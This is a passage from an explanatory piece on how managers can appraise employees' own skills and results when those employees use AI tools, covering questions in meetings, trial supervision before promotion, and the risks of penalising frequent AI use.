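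Questions in meetings are an easier way to test skill. If a colleague asks why costs rose in the north and not in the south, the analyst who wrote the report has to answer without preparation. One bad answer is weak evidence of poor skill, since a capable analyst may not remember a figure. It is more worrying if someone can never explain their own conclusions or always has to ask the AI before answering. Quiet employees may do better if the manager asks them in private.

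Before promoting someone, a manager can test the extra skills the new job requires. A candidate to supervise analysts, for example, could spend a month reviewing colleagues' reports while a specialist reviews a sample of them. The firm can then compare what the two found. This takes some of the specialist's time, but promoting the wrong person would do the firm much more harm.

Employers are also beginning to assess AI use itself. In *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, Cawley (2026) reports that bosses say AI is now an appraisal issue, and that most ordinary workers do not find it has shortened their own day. A boss who saves hours with AI may therefore expect the same of an employee whose work it helps with much less, and mistake the difference between their jobs for a lack of skill.

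Counting how often people use AI would make this worse, and penalising frequent use could lead staff to turn down good advice, as the freelancers in Almog's study did. An appraisal could instead record how good an employee's results were with whatever tools they chose and, separately, what they could explain and check alone. The record of results is a reasonable basis for a bonus, but what the employee can explain and check alone matters more when the firm is deciding whom to leave in charge.
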